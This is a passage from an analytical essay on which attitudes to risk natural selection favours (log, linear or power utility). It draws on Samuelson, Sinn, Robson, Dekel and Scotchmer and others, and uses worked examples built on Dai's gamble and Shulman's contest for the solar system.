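Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, considered this case as part of a general argument against the geometric mean as a rule for investors. He accepted that an investor who maximises the geometric mean will almost certainly end up wealthier than others after a long sequence of bets, but denied that this makes the rule optimal, or even approximately optimal, for an investor with a different utility function. His simplest counterexample was power utility, for which he found the rule suboptimal at every horizon whenever γ differs from 0. This includes negative γ, where utility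 has an upper limit but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

If utility is also finite at zero wealth, Samuelson found that no uniform strategy, meaning one that treats every level of wealth alike, is optimal. Maximising the geometric mean may be the best uniform strategy, but infinitely many similar strategies reach the same utility in the limit. The optimal strategy usually takes more risk than the geometric-mean rule at low wealth and less at high wealth.

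A planner with the utility x/(x + 10^12) shows why. Its utility is close to 0 when the total is far below 10^12 and close to 1 when it is far above. Suppose it has one founder and four periods left in Dai's gamble. Playing safe in all four would bring the total to 10^8, giving a utility of 0.0001. Gambling in all four has an expected utility of about 0.03, mainly because of the one-in-sixteen chance of reaching 10^12. If the planner already had 10^20 members and one period left, it would play safe, since it could gain very little from a good outcome.

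Whether the log rule is nearly optimal for such a planner depends on how we measure the loss. Suppose the safe option gives 20 offspring instead of 100, so that a log-utility maximiser would gamble. After 30 periods, always gambling gives this planner an expected utility of about 0.99998, and playing safe gives a utility even closer to 1, so the loss in expected utility is tiny. The loss is huge when measured in sure totals, because the planner values always gambling the same as a sure total of about 6 × 10^16, while playing safe delivers about 10^39. At high totals, the planner's relative risk aversion approaches 2, as if γ were −1, so the log rule takes far more risk than this planner should.

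In a 1974 paper, *A negative report on the `near optimality' of the max-expected-log policy*, the economist Barry Goldman considered the same question of bounded utilities over long programmes and argued against the log rule.

### What a planner should do and which planners become numerous

Samuelson's argument does not contradict the theorems of Breiman and Sinn. In a later paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he concedes that as the number of plays increases, somebody who maximises the mean log of wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one". He still prefers to act on his own tastes for risk. According to Ross (1999), some people had concluded from the growth-maximiser's almost certain victory that any other choice was irrational. Samuelson replied, in Ross's summary, that this kind of convergence is too weak to support such a strong conclusion about behaviour.

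In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, the finance scholar William Ziemba (2016) defends the log rule as an investment method but agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, which show how the choice depends on the investor. Each run starts with a fortune of 1,000, and each bet has an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake. Investors bet either the amount that maximises expected log wealth or half that amount, which roughly suits a utility with γ = −1.

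| Result after 700 bets | Full log-utility bets | Half-sized bets |
|---|---|---|
| Median fortune | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Lowest fortune | 18 | 145 |
| Runs that ended above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The full bets produced the larger fortune in the typical run but lost 98 per cent of the starting money in the worst one. An investor who minds that risk enough can reasonably bet less, although someone making the full bets will probably end up richer.

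Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it natural to say that a portfolio with a higher expected log return does better in the long run, because it almost surely takes a permanent lead. Markowitz added that this doesn't necessarily mean an investor with a finite life and spending needs should choose that portfolio.

Hanson and Dai were arguing about both issues at once. Hanson's formula concerns what a planner with a given goal should do in each period, and it is false as a general claim. Sinn's theorem concerns which choices lead to larger lineages under shared risk, whatever the planner wants, and Dai's counterexample doesn't affect it. A linear planner that gambles for 3,000 periods makes no mistake by its own standard, but it will almost certainly have far fewer descendants than one that played safe.

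Without the formula, the disagreement with Shulman is greater. Hanson had argued that a lineage could care linearly about the distant future and still make the cautious choices that selection rewards. But a linear planner would gamble, so when growth is unlimited and risk is fully shared, selection works against utility that is linear in the final total as well as against risk neutrality in each period. Among planners with very long horizons, it favours those whose utility is close to logarithmic at the totals they expect to reach.

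Hanson's reply to Shulman in *Evolved Desires* includes a second argument, which doesn't depend on the formula. Shulman had described a battle for the solar system as a gamble for nearly everything a lineage could ever win. Hanson objected that selection could not have given creatures a special attitude to the final contest of this kind, because there had been no earlier final contests for creatures with the wrong attitude to lose. Selection can shape only responses to recurring risks, and he thought it would favour log preferences over every timescale on which it operates. An intelligence that tried to infer its very long-term preferences from its shorter-term ones would then most naturally extend log utility to the whole future.

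One can also reason in reverse from the formula, inferring final goals from evolved choices, because a creature that always maximises expected log growth behaves exactly like a planner with log utility over the final total. But its past choices don't prove that it has such a goal. A creature with no view about the distant future could have evolved the same habits, and so could one that had never faced a gamble on which log utility and its own utility differ. Extending the pattern to a final, unprecedented gamble therefore means guessing what the creature would want.

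Hanson took a simpler view in two later posts on evolved values, neither of which mentions log utility. In *On Evolved Values* (December 2021), he predicted that with enough further evolution our descendants will probably know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants. He left aside, as one of the "details", whether they will care equally about risks that are correlated across descendants and risks that are not. He partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*, where he suggested that conscious minds may profess other values to make a good impression and attract allies.

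## Extinction and a contest for a limited total

Unlike the planners in the last section, who had unlimited room to grow, Shulman's lineages can gain only a limited amount. Hanson's *Evolved Desires* quotes a passage in which Shulman says that a lineage that destroyed all other life in the Solar System before any colonisation probe escaped would gain nearly the most that physics allows. Shulman's creatures value their share of the accessible resources almost linearly, so they value a 1 per cent chance of that victory about as much as an even division of the resources with 99 other lineages, with nothing lost in the process.

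Shulman thought the main proof for log utility depended on extinction, which becomes almost certain if a lineage repeats a dangerous gamble forever. He argued that in a finite history with a maximum total, the expected total could not grow large enough for an agent with linear utility to accept near-certain extinction.

But Sinn's theorem doesn't depend on extinction, and after only 30 periods of Dai's gamble the safe lineage is very probably ahead. The objection that the number of gambles is finite is therefore weak unless that number is small or the options are nearly equal. The limit on population size matters more, because it rules out the enormous populations that give a linear planner its reason to gamble.

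### A cap on the total

Suppose an agent starts with one founder, faces Dai's gamble for 30 periods, and values its final total linearly up to a cap, with no extra value above it. Always playing safe produces 10^60 members. The table shows the expected fraction of the cap that each fixed policy achieves.

| Cap | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| 10^45 | 100% | 57% |
| 10^60 | 100% | 4.9% |
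| 4.5 × 10^61 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10^63 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10^90 | one part in 10^30 | about one part in 10^9 |

With a cap of 10^60, the gambler needs at least twenty good periods to reach the cap, and the chance of that is 4.9 per cent. Further good periods add nothing, so gambling loses its large advantage in the average. If the cap is c times the safe yield, with c between 1 and 1,000, the gambler's expected total is about (0.021c + 0.028) times the safe yield. Gambling becomes better when c passes 45. No history can exceed 10^90, so a cap at that level does not change the comparison.

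The cap matters even more if the bad outcome leaves no offspring, which is closer to the case Shulman had in mind. A lineage that always gambles then has less than one chance in a billion of surviving 30 periods. Its expected total is still about 10^81 without a cap, but a cap of 10^60 reduces that to less than a billionth of what the safe policy yields.

However, the figure of 45 applies only to agents that never change strategy. In the original gamble, each good period leaves a lineage ten times larger than a safe period would, and each bad one leaves it a hundred times smaller. An agent could gamble until it was ten times ahead of the safe path and then play safe. It has about a 62 per cent chance of reaching that lead within 30 periods, so this plan beats constant safety once the cap is more than about 1.6 times the safe yield. With a cap of 10^63, an agent that gambles until it is a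 thousand times ahead has a 23 per cent chance of filling the cap, compared with 2 per cent if it never stops gambling.

A finite prize therefore makes a linear agent cautious when safe growth can reach the cap, or come close, before the deadline. Such an agent can play safe in every period and grow as fast as one with log utility, so selection need not remove it. This supports Shulman's claim that linear utility over the final total can survive, but the agent survives by behaving cautiously, as Hanson predicted. If safe growth would fall well short of the cap, a linear agent gambles and will probably end up with fewer descendants than a cautious rival.

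The calculation also gives each lineage its own cap. If rivals draw on the same resources, a lineage that grows slowly because its deadline is far away may lose the space to them.

### A contest with no precedent

Hanson objected that selection can't have produced a special attitude to a final contest, because no such contest had occurred before. He is right, but selection can't have fitted log utility to such a contest either. A creature that owns 1 per cent of the resources and has log utility over its final share would refuse to stake them on a 99.99 per cent chance of getting everything, because losing would leave it with nothing. Selection would have produced such an extreme refusal only if the creature's ancestors had often faced gambles with everything at stake and had been able to decline them.

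A lineage might not be able to decline a war. If a rival is going to attack anyway, refusing to fight doesn't guarantee that the lineage keeps its 1 per cent. When every option carries some risk of losing everything, log utility assigns them all a value of minus infinity, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

Shulman's prediction that linear utility will "tend to win out" depends on how many such contests there are. Suppose a lineage can exchange its sure 1 per cent of the total for a 2 per cent chance of all of it. A linear agent accepts, and in 98 per cent of cases it loses everything. If there is only one contest, a cautious lineage will therefore probably outlast a linear one. If ten thousand solar systems each hold such a contest, the linear agents will almost certainly end up with about twice as much in total as they would have kept by declining.

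Linear utility doesn't necessarily favour war either. Shulman's comparison assumes that dividing the resources uses none of them up, and it leaves out what fighting would destroy. If a war used up a tenth of the resources, a 1 per cent chance of winning would be worth only 0.9 per cent of the original total, and a linear agent would prefer an even division.

### When the growth factor can be zero

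The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero. If an option has even a one-in-a-billion chance of a growth factor of zero, its expected log growth is minus infinity and its geometric mean is zero, however good its other outcomes are. An agent with log utility will therefore reject that option whenever one without this risk is available.

Sinn reaches the same conclusion by comparing two lineages. A lineage that never risks extinction eventually outlasts one that accepts a fixed risk in every period, so he argues that evolution ranks survival above growth "lexicographically", meaning that no amount of extra growth makes up for a loss of safety.

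He supports this with a biologist's remark that, among the trillions of ancestors of anyone alive today, not one died before reaching reproductive age. The remark is true, but it is little evidence of how cautious those ancestors were, because it would also be true of the living members of a lineage that took terrible risks and happened to win every time.

Sinn accepts that survival probabilities have only limited significance when every lineage runs some risk. Suppose that one lineage has a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in each period and another has a 0.2 per cent chance but grows 1 per cent faster. After 1,000 periods, the first has a 37 per cent chance of surviving and the second a 14 per cent chance. But if they started at the same size and both survive, the second will be about 21,000 times as large. Expected log growth is minus infinity for both, so it doesn't show whether the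 extra growth outweighs the extra danger.

Very small risks also take a long time to matter. With a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction per period, a lineage has an even chance of lasting almost 700 million periods. If room is limited, a lineage that takes this risk and grows 1 per cent faster could crowd out a perfectly safe one long before then. Sinn's two lineages do not compete for space, so slow growth never threatens their survival. His strict ranking holds only if there is a riskless option and enough room for the lineage that chooses it.

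Ruth Mace and Alasdair Houston described a similar trade-off in 1989 for herders in the arid north of Kenya. Goat herds grow about three times as fast as camel herds, even allowing for the goats' heavier losses in droughts, but good years cannot make up for a year in which the household fails. A household with a mixed herd of mostly camels has nearly a 70 per cent chance of surviving in the long term, compared with 0.4 per cent for one that keeps only goats. The herders prefer mixed herds and buy many more camels once they are wealthy enough.

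An organism could avoid such losses without log utility by judging options on their average number of offspring but giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. Economists call this pessimistic weighting. In Dai's gamble, the organism would choose the safe option if it gave the bad outcome a weight of more than about 90 per cent, instead of its actual probability of 50 per cent. A weight of about 97 per cent would reduce the value of the risky option to its geometric mean of 31.6. If the bad outcome were zero, however, the geometric mean would also be zero, and no weight below 100 per cent would reduce the value that far. Pessimistic weighting can therefore make an organism wary of zeros without making it refuse every gamble that includes one.

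Not every zero ends a lineage, since a bird that raises no chicks this year may breed again next year. The extreme aversion applies to zeros that multiply all later growth, such as the death of every member of the lineage.

### The chance of having descendants forever

The geometric mean is zero for any gamble that could leave a whole lineage with no offspring at once, so it cannot rank such gambles against each other. The economist Levy, in *Evolution of Risk Aversion*, proposes ranking gambles by the probability that an individual's line of descendants never dies out, assuming that risks are independent. He credits the idea to a 1977 dissertation by J. R. Meginniss.

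Levy compares two inherited gambles. Gamble A gives no offspring with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.7. Gamble B gives none with probability 0.8 and nine with probability 0.2. B has the higher average, 1.8 offspring compared with 1.4, but its lines of descent are much more likely to die out.

Let x be the probability that the line of an individual with gamble A eventually fails. The line fails at once if the individual has no offspring (probability 0.3). If it has two (probability 0.7), both of their lines must fail, which has probability x². So x = 0.3 + 0.7x². The solution below 1 is 3/7, so an individual with A has about a 57 per cent chance of having descendants forever. For B, the equation is x = 0.8 + 0.2x⁹, and the chance is about 16 per cent.

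The criterion leads to risk aversion because each extra offspring raises the chance of a permanent line of descendants by less than the one before. With A's value of x, that chance is 57 per cent with one offspring, 82 per cent with two and 92 per cent with three. Levy proves that if every risk-averse agent would prefer one gamble to another, the preferred gamble also offers the better chance of a permanent line.

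To find the utility function that best matches this criterion, he generated 1,000 random gambles with up to ten offspring and compared the chance of a permanent line with the expected utility under several common functions. Power utility matched far better than linear, exponential or quadratic utility, and the fit was very good for γ between 0 and about 0.5. Agents with γ in this range are more cautious than a risk-neutral agent but less cautious than one with log utility. He could not test log utility because some gambles had a possible outcome of zero.

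Levy also considers a one-off gamble between gaining and losing one offspring. If each offspring's line fails with probability x, the gamble improves the chance of a permanent line only when the probability of a gain is above 1/(1 + x). This amounts to weighting a loss 1/x times as heavily as an equal gain. Experiments on loss aversion typically put that ratio at about 2.2, which implies an x of about 0.45 and a 55 per cent chance that each offspring's line is permanent.

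Levy notes that this is close to a 1967 estimate of 54 per cent for Mexico and Israel. But the same researchers' estimate for the United States was 20 per cent, which would imply a ratio of only 1.25. Levy thinks countries with larger families are a better guide to the conditions in which human preferences evolved. The match is suggestive but depends heavily on which population one chooses.

A larger difficulty is that B's disadvantage mostly affects small lineages. A B lineage that starts with 100 members has less than a one in ten million chance of dying out, and it will grow about 29 per cent faster than an A lineage in each generation. Levy replies that survival still matters for diversity. If each founder carries a different combination of other genes, about 57 of A's 100 combinations will survive, compared with 16 of B's. That would help A if the environment changed so much that only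 a few combinations could survive, but the change would have to come before B's faster growth had crowded A out. Levy presents his criterion as a complement to average growth, and this example supports that more modest claim.

### When nobody knows the size of the prize

Hanson had asked in the comments on his post what would happen if lineages competed directly. Dai answered that this would be a two-player game, and that he didn't know whether anyone could prove a result as general as Sinn's for such a game. He gave the example of a universe with a limit that nobody knows.

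In Dai's example, everyone believes that the universe can support at most 10^100 creatures with probability 0.9999, and at most 10^200 with probability 0.0001. Two lineages fight a war at the start, and each prepares for either the smaller universe or the larger one. If they prepare for different universes, the one that guessed correctly wins. If they prepare for the same one, they reach a stalemate. Dai concluded that creatures that value their numbers linearly will prepare for the larger universe, while creatures with log utility will prepare for the smaller one.

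The example needs two more assumptions. The first is that a defeated lineage keeps one member, because if losing meant extinction, the log creatures would assign minus infinity to any plan that might lose. The second is that a stalemate divides the universe equally. The linear creatures then get an expected population of about 10^196 by preparing for the larger universe, twice what they would get from a stalemate. The log creatures get an expected log population of 99.99 by preparing for the smaller universe, compared with about 99.7 from a stalemate. Each side's choice is its best one whatever the other does.

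The log creatures win the war with a probability of 99.99 per cent, but the linear creatures make up all but about one part in 10^96 of the expected population.

Shulman's linear creatures differ from Dai's because their utility is linear in the fraction of the accessible resources they hold, and all of a small universe is the same fraction as all of a large one. They would prepare for the smaller universe, because that gives them a 99.99 per cent chance of having nearly everything. An agent that values its share linearly therefore has no incentive to bet on an unlikely but enormous universe, though it is still willing to gamble for a larger share of the universe it is in.

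### Contests in which the winner takes everything

Smaller versions of Shulman's final battle recur in nature. In some species, a few males father most of the young and many others father none. Such contests seem likely to favour risk-takers, because a male that narrowly loses gains no more than one that loses badly.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that the result depends on the size of the contest. In their main model, a very large population divides at random into groups of m players in each generation. Each player independently draws a score from an inherited lottery. The player with the highest score in a group leaves m offspring, who inherit its lottery, and the others leave none.

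In groups of two, taking risks may or may not be an advantage. Dekel and Scotchmer compare a certain score of 1 with two lotteries that have the same average. The first lottery gives 1.5 with probability two-thirds and otherwise 0, so it beats the certain score two times out of three. The second gives 2.5 with probability one-third and otherwise 0.25, so it loses to the certain score two times out of three, but it beats the first lottery five times out of nine. Each of the three options therefore beats one rival and loses to the other more often than not, as in rock-paper-scissors.

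If the numbers in Dai's gamble are scores instead of offspring, a risky player and a safe player each win half the time when they compete in pairs. In groups of three or more, the risky option spreads whatever the mixture of players and eventually takes over. A risky player facing two safe ones wins half the time, which is more than its fair share of one-third. A safe player facing two risky ones wins only if both have bad luck, which happens a quarter of the time.

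Dekel and Scotchmer prove that, in large groups, selection favours a lottery that "tail dominates" the others, meaning that it offers a better chance of the highest scores. The lottery's average hardly matters. For example, a lottery that gives a score of 101 one time in ten and 1 otherwise averages only 11, but it would still take over from a guaranteed score of 100 in groups of 35 or more, because somebody who chose it will usually get the top score.

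Dekel and Scotchmer found that the effect can be weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest whose winner produces the entire next generation than when it competes in many separate groups. Suppose one lottery gives 1 or 2 and another gives 0 or 2, with each outcome equally likely. The first is better, and it takes over when there are many separate groups. In one very large contest, though, somebody almost always scores 2, so the difference between 0 and 1 almost never decides the winner. If rare mutations switch offspring from one lottery to the other, each type dominates the population about half the time.

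Selection in the single contest reliably favours a lottery whose highest possible score exceeds its rival's, provided that the population is large and mutations are suitably rare. Dai's risky option has a higher maximum than its rival (1,000 against 100), but many other risky options do not.

These players take risks with their scores, but they choose the same lottery as an agent that is risk-neutral about offspring. The winner always gets m offspring, so the lottery with the best chance of winning also gives the highest expected number of offspring. With many separate contests, the model therefore fits Shulman's linear valuation of a limited total, even when the players' behaviour looks reckless.

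Dekel and Scotchmer also looked for contests like these among animals. In one study of elephant seals, only 8.8 per cent of males ever bred. In the mammals they considered, no single male fathered the whole next generation, so the model with many small groups fits better. They suggest that such contests among our ancestors might help explain why men take more risks than women on average, but they describe the evidence for a link between species as circumstantial.

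## Luck that strikes individuals or regions separately

Most of the results so far depend on shared risk, with one coin toss per period for the whole lineage. If each member taking the risky option in Dai's gamble instead tosses its own coin, a large lineage of risk-takers multiplies by about 500.5 per period, while one that plays safe multiplies by 100. Evolution then favours risk neutrality about offspring number.

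Even a lineage with a single founder will probably do better by gambling. It has one member until its first good toss, which gives it 1,000, and from then on the members' good and bad luck largely cancels out. After 30 periods it is behind a safe lineage only if its first eight tosses were all bad. Its chance of being ahead is therefore about 99.6 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent when the whole lineage shares one coin.

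The risk of leaving no offspring also matters much less when luck strikes individuals separately. If the bad outcome left no offspring, a lineage with one founder would have an even chance of dying out in the first period. But in a lineage of 1,000 members, the chance that all of them would fail in the same period is about one in 10^301.

This is consistent with Sinn's theorem, which concerns the growth factor of the whole lineage. With separate luck, that factor is almost always close to 500.5, so its expected base-10 logarithm is about 2.7. A creature with log utility over its own offspring would instead use the expected log of its individual result, which is 1.5, so it would play safe and its lineage would soon fall behind.

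### Combining the two kinds of risk

In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), which Hanson cited in 1997, Robson worked out which attitude to risk selection favours when individuals face both independent and shared risk. If the environment never changes, the type with the highest expected number of offspring wins. If the environment varies at random, the winning type is less averse to independent risk than to risk that is correlated across all individuals. The argument uses the law of large numbers twice.

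1. In each period the environment is in one of several states, such as a wet year or a dry one. State s has probability p_s, whatever happened in earlier periods.
2. Within a state, each member draws its number of offspring separately, with an average of m_s. A large lineage therefore grows by a factor very close to m_s.
3. Over many periods, state s occurs in about a fraction p_s of them. The lineage's average log growth per period therefore settles at Σ p_s log m_s.

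We can therefore compare two ways of choosing by averaging the offspring over individuals within each state, then taking the expected log of those averages across states. This gives risk neutrality if there is only one state, and log utility if all members have the same luck within each state.

A variant of Dai's gamble covers the cases in between. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. In a good year most risk-takers leave 1,000 offspring and the rest leave 1, and in a bad year the proportions are reversed. However large the majority is, an individual that can't tell which kind of year it is in has an even chance of either result.

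| Risk-takers who have the majority's luck | Growth factor in a good year | Growth factor in a bad year | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 |
| 99% | 990 | 11 | 104 |
| 90% | 900 | 101 | 301 |
| 50% | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500.5 |

The risky option beats the safe option's 100 even if only 1 per cent of risk-takers escape the common luck. In a bad year those few leave 1,000 offspring each, so the lineage grows elevenfold instead of staying the same size. Hanson had told Dai that a model of fully correlated risk was the right one for studying the correlated part of any risk. But in this gamble, the result for fully correlated risk no longer holds once the correlation is slightly less than complete. That slight difference matters so much because the good outcome is a thousand times the bad one.

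Robson and Robalino give an example with deaths instead of births, in which a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 97 per cent of the population. This adds about 1 percentage point to an individual's annual risk of death. But it lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points a year, because 0.01 × ln 0.03 is about −0.035. If the same risk of death struck individuals separately, growth would fall by only about 1 point. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence from Hu and colleagues (2023) that only about 1 per cent of humanity's ancestors survived an event somewhat less than a million years ago.

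Robson's criterion can even favour a gamble that looks worse to the individual taking it. A shared gamble that gives every member of a lineage either 100 or 1,100 offspring has a better good outcome and a better bad outcome than Dai's risky option, at the same odds. Yet its long-run growth factor is about 332, the geometric mean of 100 and 1,100, so a lineage that takes Dai's option with separate luck outgrows one that takes the shared gamble. No utility function defined only over an individual's own offspring could produce that choice, because it depends on whether other members of the lineage have the same luck.

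If members can tell what kind of year is coming, they should maximise expected offspring for that kind of year. In the table's case where 99 per cent have the majority's luck, a lineage that gambles in good years and plays safe in bad ones grows by about 315 per period, three times as fast as one that always gambles. Robson and Robalino call this ability to adjust "plasticity" and expect selection to favour it wherever the environment gives a usable signal.

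*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses a long-run measure of the same form, the geometric mean across generations of the arithmetic mean fitness of a program's descendants. Each program's fitness is fixed in the model, so there are no shared shocks, and the averages change only because later generations contain different programs.

Robson's contrast between the two kinds of risk assumes that generations are separate; in some models with continuous time it disappears.

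### Caution about food in animals that are neutral about offspring

Robson and Robalino point out that when luck strikes individuals or regions separately, the function that turns food into expected offspring serves as a utility function. Selection favours the gamble over food that yields the most offspring on average, so it favours caution about food when each extra unit adds fewer expected offspring than the last.

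Suppose an animal's number of surviving young equals the square root of the units of food it gets. One feeding ground always provides 4 units, enough for two young. Another provides either nothing or 9 units, with equal chances, so an animal that feeds there raises either no young or three. The uncertain ground provides more food on average (4.5 units rather than 4), but animals that feed there raise fewer young on average (1.5 rather than 2). Selection therefore favours animals that prefer the reliable ground. They treat food as an agent with γ = ½ would, although they are risk-neutral about offspring. If the number of young rose with the logarithm of food instead, selection would produce log utility over food without any shared risk.

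This makes caution about food or money weak evidence for Hanson's account. People might be cautious because their ancestors' lineages faced shared risks, or because each extra unit of wealth added fewer surviving children than the one before. Dai favoured the second explanation.

Returns don't diminish everywhere, though. Someone close to starvation may gain little from slightly more food but a great deal from enough to survive the season. The Stanford course notes *Risk, Uncertainty, and Decision-Making* illustrate this with 1996 results from Milner-Gulland and colleagues on farmers' choice of crops. The farmers nearest destitution chose maize, because a bumper crop was their only chance of escaping poverty. Richer farmers switched to millet, which has a lower potential yield but varies less.

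Robson and Robalino argue that selection produces preferences about food, instead of leaving animals to learn which choices lead to more young, because an animal has too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A leaves one offspring with probability one-third and two with probability two-thirds, and option B reverses these probabilities. Suppose an animal tries each option once and commits to whichever gave it more young, choosing at random if they tie. It will commit to B, the worse option, a third of the time. An animal that inherits a preference for A averages about 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for the one that learns.

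Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, showed that individuals can adapt quickly to gambles with unknown odds if their utility reflects their rate of producing expected offspring. Selection determines how much they value each outcome, and they learn for themselves how likely it is.

Inherited utility may also depart from risk neutrality because animals choose imprecisely. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated agents that usually picked the gamble they valued more but sometimes picked the other. With 15 competing strategies, risk neutrality won when choices were fairly precise, and risk-seeking did better when they were noisy. When 1,000 randomly generated strategies competed in each of 10,000 environments, the winners tended to be risk-seeking. Wu and Pulcu found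 that these strategies tracked differences in expected value more closely. The agents reproduced faster because they chose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often, not because extra risk was valuable in itself.

### Small populations

In a small population, good and bad luck cancel out less completely. The population geneticist John Gillespie calculated the resulting disadvantage in the 1970s, and Schreiber (2015) presents his two results together. Both apply to types whose average number of offspring, μ, is close to 1.

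- In a very large population whose luck varies only from one generation to the next, selection favours the type with the higher μ − τ²/2, where τ² is the variance between generations. This is the familiar penalty for shared risk, and it approximates the geometric mean.
- In a population of N individuals whose luck varies only within each generation, selection favours the type with the higher μ − σ²/N, where σ² is the variance between individuals.

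The same amount of variance therefore reduces fitness N/2 times as much when everyone shares it as when it affects each individual separately. In a population of 1,000, that is 500 times as much.

The penalty for separate risk arises because individuals compete for a limited number of places. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, illustrate this with a population of two, in which each individual's chance of being the parent of any member of the next generation is proportional to its payoff. Suppose one individual always gets 10 and the other, the gambler, gets either 5 or 15 with equal chances. The first individual's expected share of the next generation is two-thirds when the gambler gets 5 and two-fifths when the gambler gets 15. Its average share is therefore 53 per cent, although both individuals have the same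 average payoff. A good result for the gambler also raises the total payoff, so it adds less to the gambler's share than a bad result takes away. In a larger population, one individual's luck has less effect on the total.

As Shpak points out in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, a riskier type with a higher average can therefore lose in a small population and win in a large one. Suppose one type always leaves one offspring, and another has equal chances of leaving none or an average of 2.02. The risky type averages 1.01 offspring, with a variance of about 1.02. By Gillespie's formula, it has the advantage only in populations of more than about 100. Lehmann and Balloux (2007) write in *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations* that biologists probably neglected Gillespie's idea because they generally agreed that natural populations are large.

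Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, tested the effect with gambles that all had the same average payoff. Each simulated agent inherited a number χ between 0 and 1 and gambled once in its life. It received a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, so an agent with χ = 1 took no risk, while one with a low χ had a small chance of a large payoff. In populations of 100, the average χ after 950 generations was 0.69, compared with the 0.5 expected without selection. Caution evolved only in populations of fewer than about 1,000 agents.

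Larger populations also evolved caution if they consisted of small groups. Hintze and colleagues divided 16,384 agents into 128 groups of 128, and group size determined the result even when half of each group moved every generation. They suggest that human caution could have evolved because our ancestors lived in groups of about 150. For caution to evolve, the gamble also had to be rare and have a large effect on reproduction, as competition for a mate might.

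Kolodny and Stern got a different result with the payoffs from their two-individual example. They started each population with equal numbers of cautious and risky agents and ran it until one type took over. The cautious type took over in 53 to 56 per cent of runs, with no clear difference between populations of 10 and 1,000. They attribute the disagreement to small differences between the models.

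Probably the most important of those differences are that Hintze and colleagues stopped after 950 generations and that new mutations kept arising at a constant rate. In a larger population, selection against variance is weaker in each generation, but chance also takes proportionally longer to eliminate either type. These effects cancel out if the simulation runs until one type has taken over. A standard approximation for the chance of taking over gives about 56 per cent for these payoffs at any population size. In their simulation, weak selection in a large population had less time to act and more mutation to overcome, so their threshold of 1,000 partly reflects how they set it up.

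In both studies the options had equal averages, so even a tiny penalty could determine which one selection favoured. Dai's risky option has five times the average of the safe one. In a population of two, with one parent of each kind and survivors picked at random from their offspring, the risky parent's expected share of the next generation is about 46 per cent. In a population of three, the risky option's expected share rises whatever the mixture of parents. Selection in small populations therefore favours mild caution about separate risks, but nothing close to log utility.

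### A lineage that spreads over several regions

Dai also objected to Sinn's assumption that luck stays perfectly correlated however large a lineage becomes. A larger lineage can send its members to more places, where they face different weather, predators and diseases. He imagined a population that splits in two whenever it reaches a certain size, after which each half has separate luck. He argued that such populations are like individuals with uncorrelated risks, so selection does not favour risk aversion in them.

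Whether he is right depends on what the populations do after they split. Suppose the risky lineage occupies two regions, each with its own coin, and its members mix and spread out evenly again after every period. In a quarter of periods both coins are bad, and the lineage does not grow. In another quarter both are good, and it multiplies by 1,000. In the remaining half one coin is good and the other bad, and it multiplies by 500.5. The expected base-10 log of the growth factor is ½ × 2.70 + ¼ × 3, or about 2.10, which corresponds to multiplying by about 126 per period.

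Two regions are therefore enough for the risky option to beat the safe one, though every member still gambles. The advantage is small compared with the variation, so the expected lead takes about 150 periods to equal one standard deviation with two regions, and about six with three.

If the regions instead stay separate for ever, each region's population is a lineage with a single shared coin, and its growth settles at 31.6 per period. Adding up a fixed number of such populations doesn't change the long-run rate. The total of fifty populations, for example, is never more than fifty times the largest, and the effect of that factor on the growth rate per period shrinks towards zero over time.

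Separate regions can still help the risky lineage for a while, as in the example of the fifty planets. With fifty regions, it has about a 66 per cent chance of being larger in total after 30 periods, but only about a 1 per cent chance after 100.

| Arrangement of the risky lineage | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|
| One region | 31.6 |
| Two regions, mixed every period | 126 |
| Three regions, mixed every period | 240 |
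| Ten regions, mixed every period | 470 |
| Any fixed number of regions, never mixed | 31.6 |
| Each region divides in two every ten periods, never mixed | 105 |
| Each region divides in two every period, never mixed | 500.5 |

The last two rows cover lineages that keep founding new regions, assuming each division sends half the members to the new region. Founding helps even without later mixing, because more regions produce more histories, some of them unusually lucky. If every region divides once in ten periods, there are eventually enough regions for some to have had good luck in about 68 per cent of periods. In those regions, every 100 members would become about 113 per period without the divisions, and become about 105 with them, just above the safe option. If regions divide only once in eleven periods, the risky option just falls short of the safe one.

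When every region divides in every period, the growth rate reaches the full arithmetic mean. With a single shared coin, most of the average came from histories in which about 99.9 per cent of periods were good. A lineage whose regions double in number every period has just enough regions for some to have such histories, so its long-run growth rate equals the average.

Dai's own version can reach the same rate. Suppose a region has room for 1,000 members. A good period gives them a million offspring, enough to fill 1,000 regions, and a bad one gives them just enough to refill their own. Each region therefore behaves like an individual that leaves either 1 or 1,000 offspring. Once there are many regions, their number grows by a factor of about 500.5 per period.

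On a finite planet, the lineage must eventually stop founding new regions. After that, its growth depends on how much the existing regions mix, and competition for room limits how long any growth can last.

Some luck, such as a global change in climate, may also affect every region. Suppose that in some periods all risk-takers leave only one offspring, and in the others their luck is fully separate. The risky option still wins unless these common failures occur in more than about a quarter of periods. Dai could think of no common risk in our evolutionary past except something like a supernova or a large asteroid strike, and caution would not have helped our ancestors survive those. Droughts and epidemics that spread across regions are less extreme, but a lineage might avoid some of their effects by choosing differently.

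### Dispersal between varying habitats

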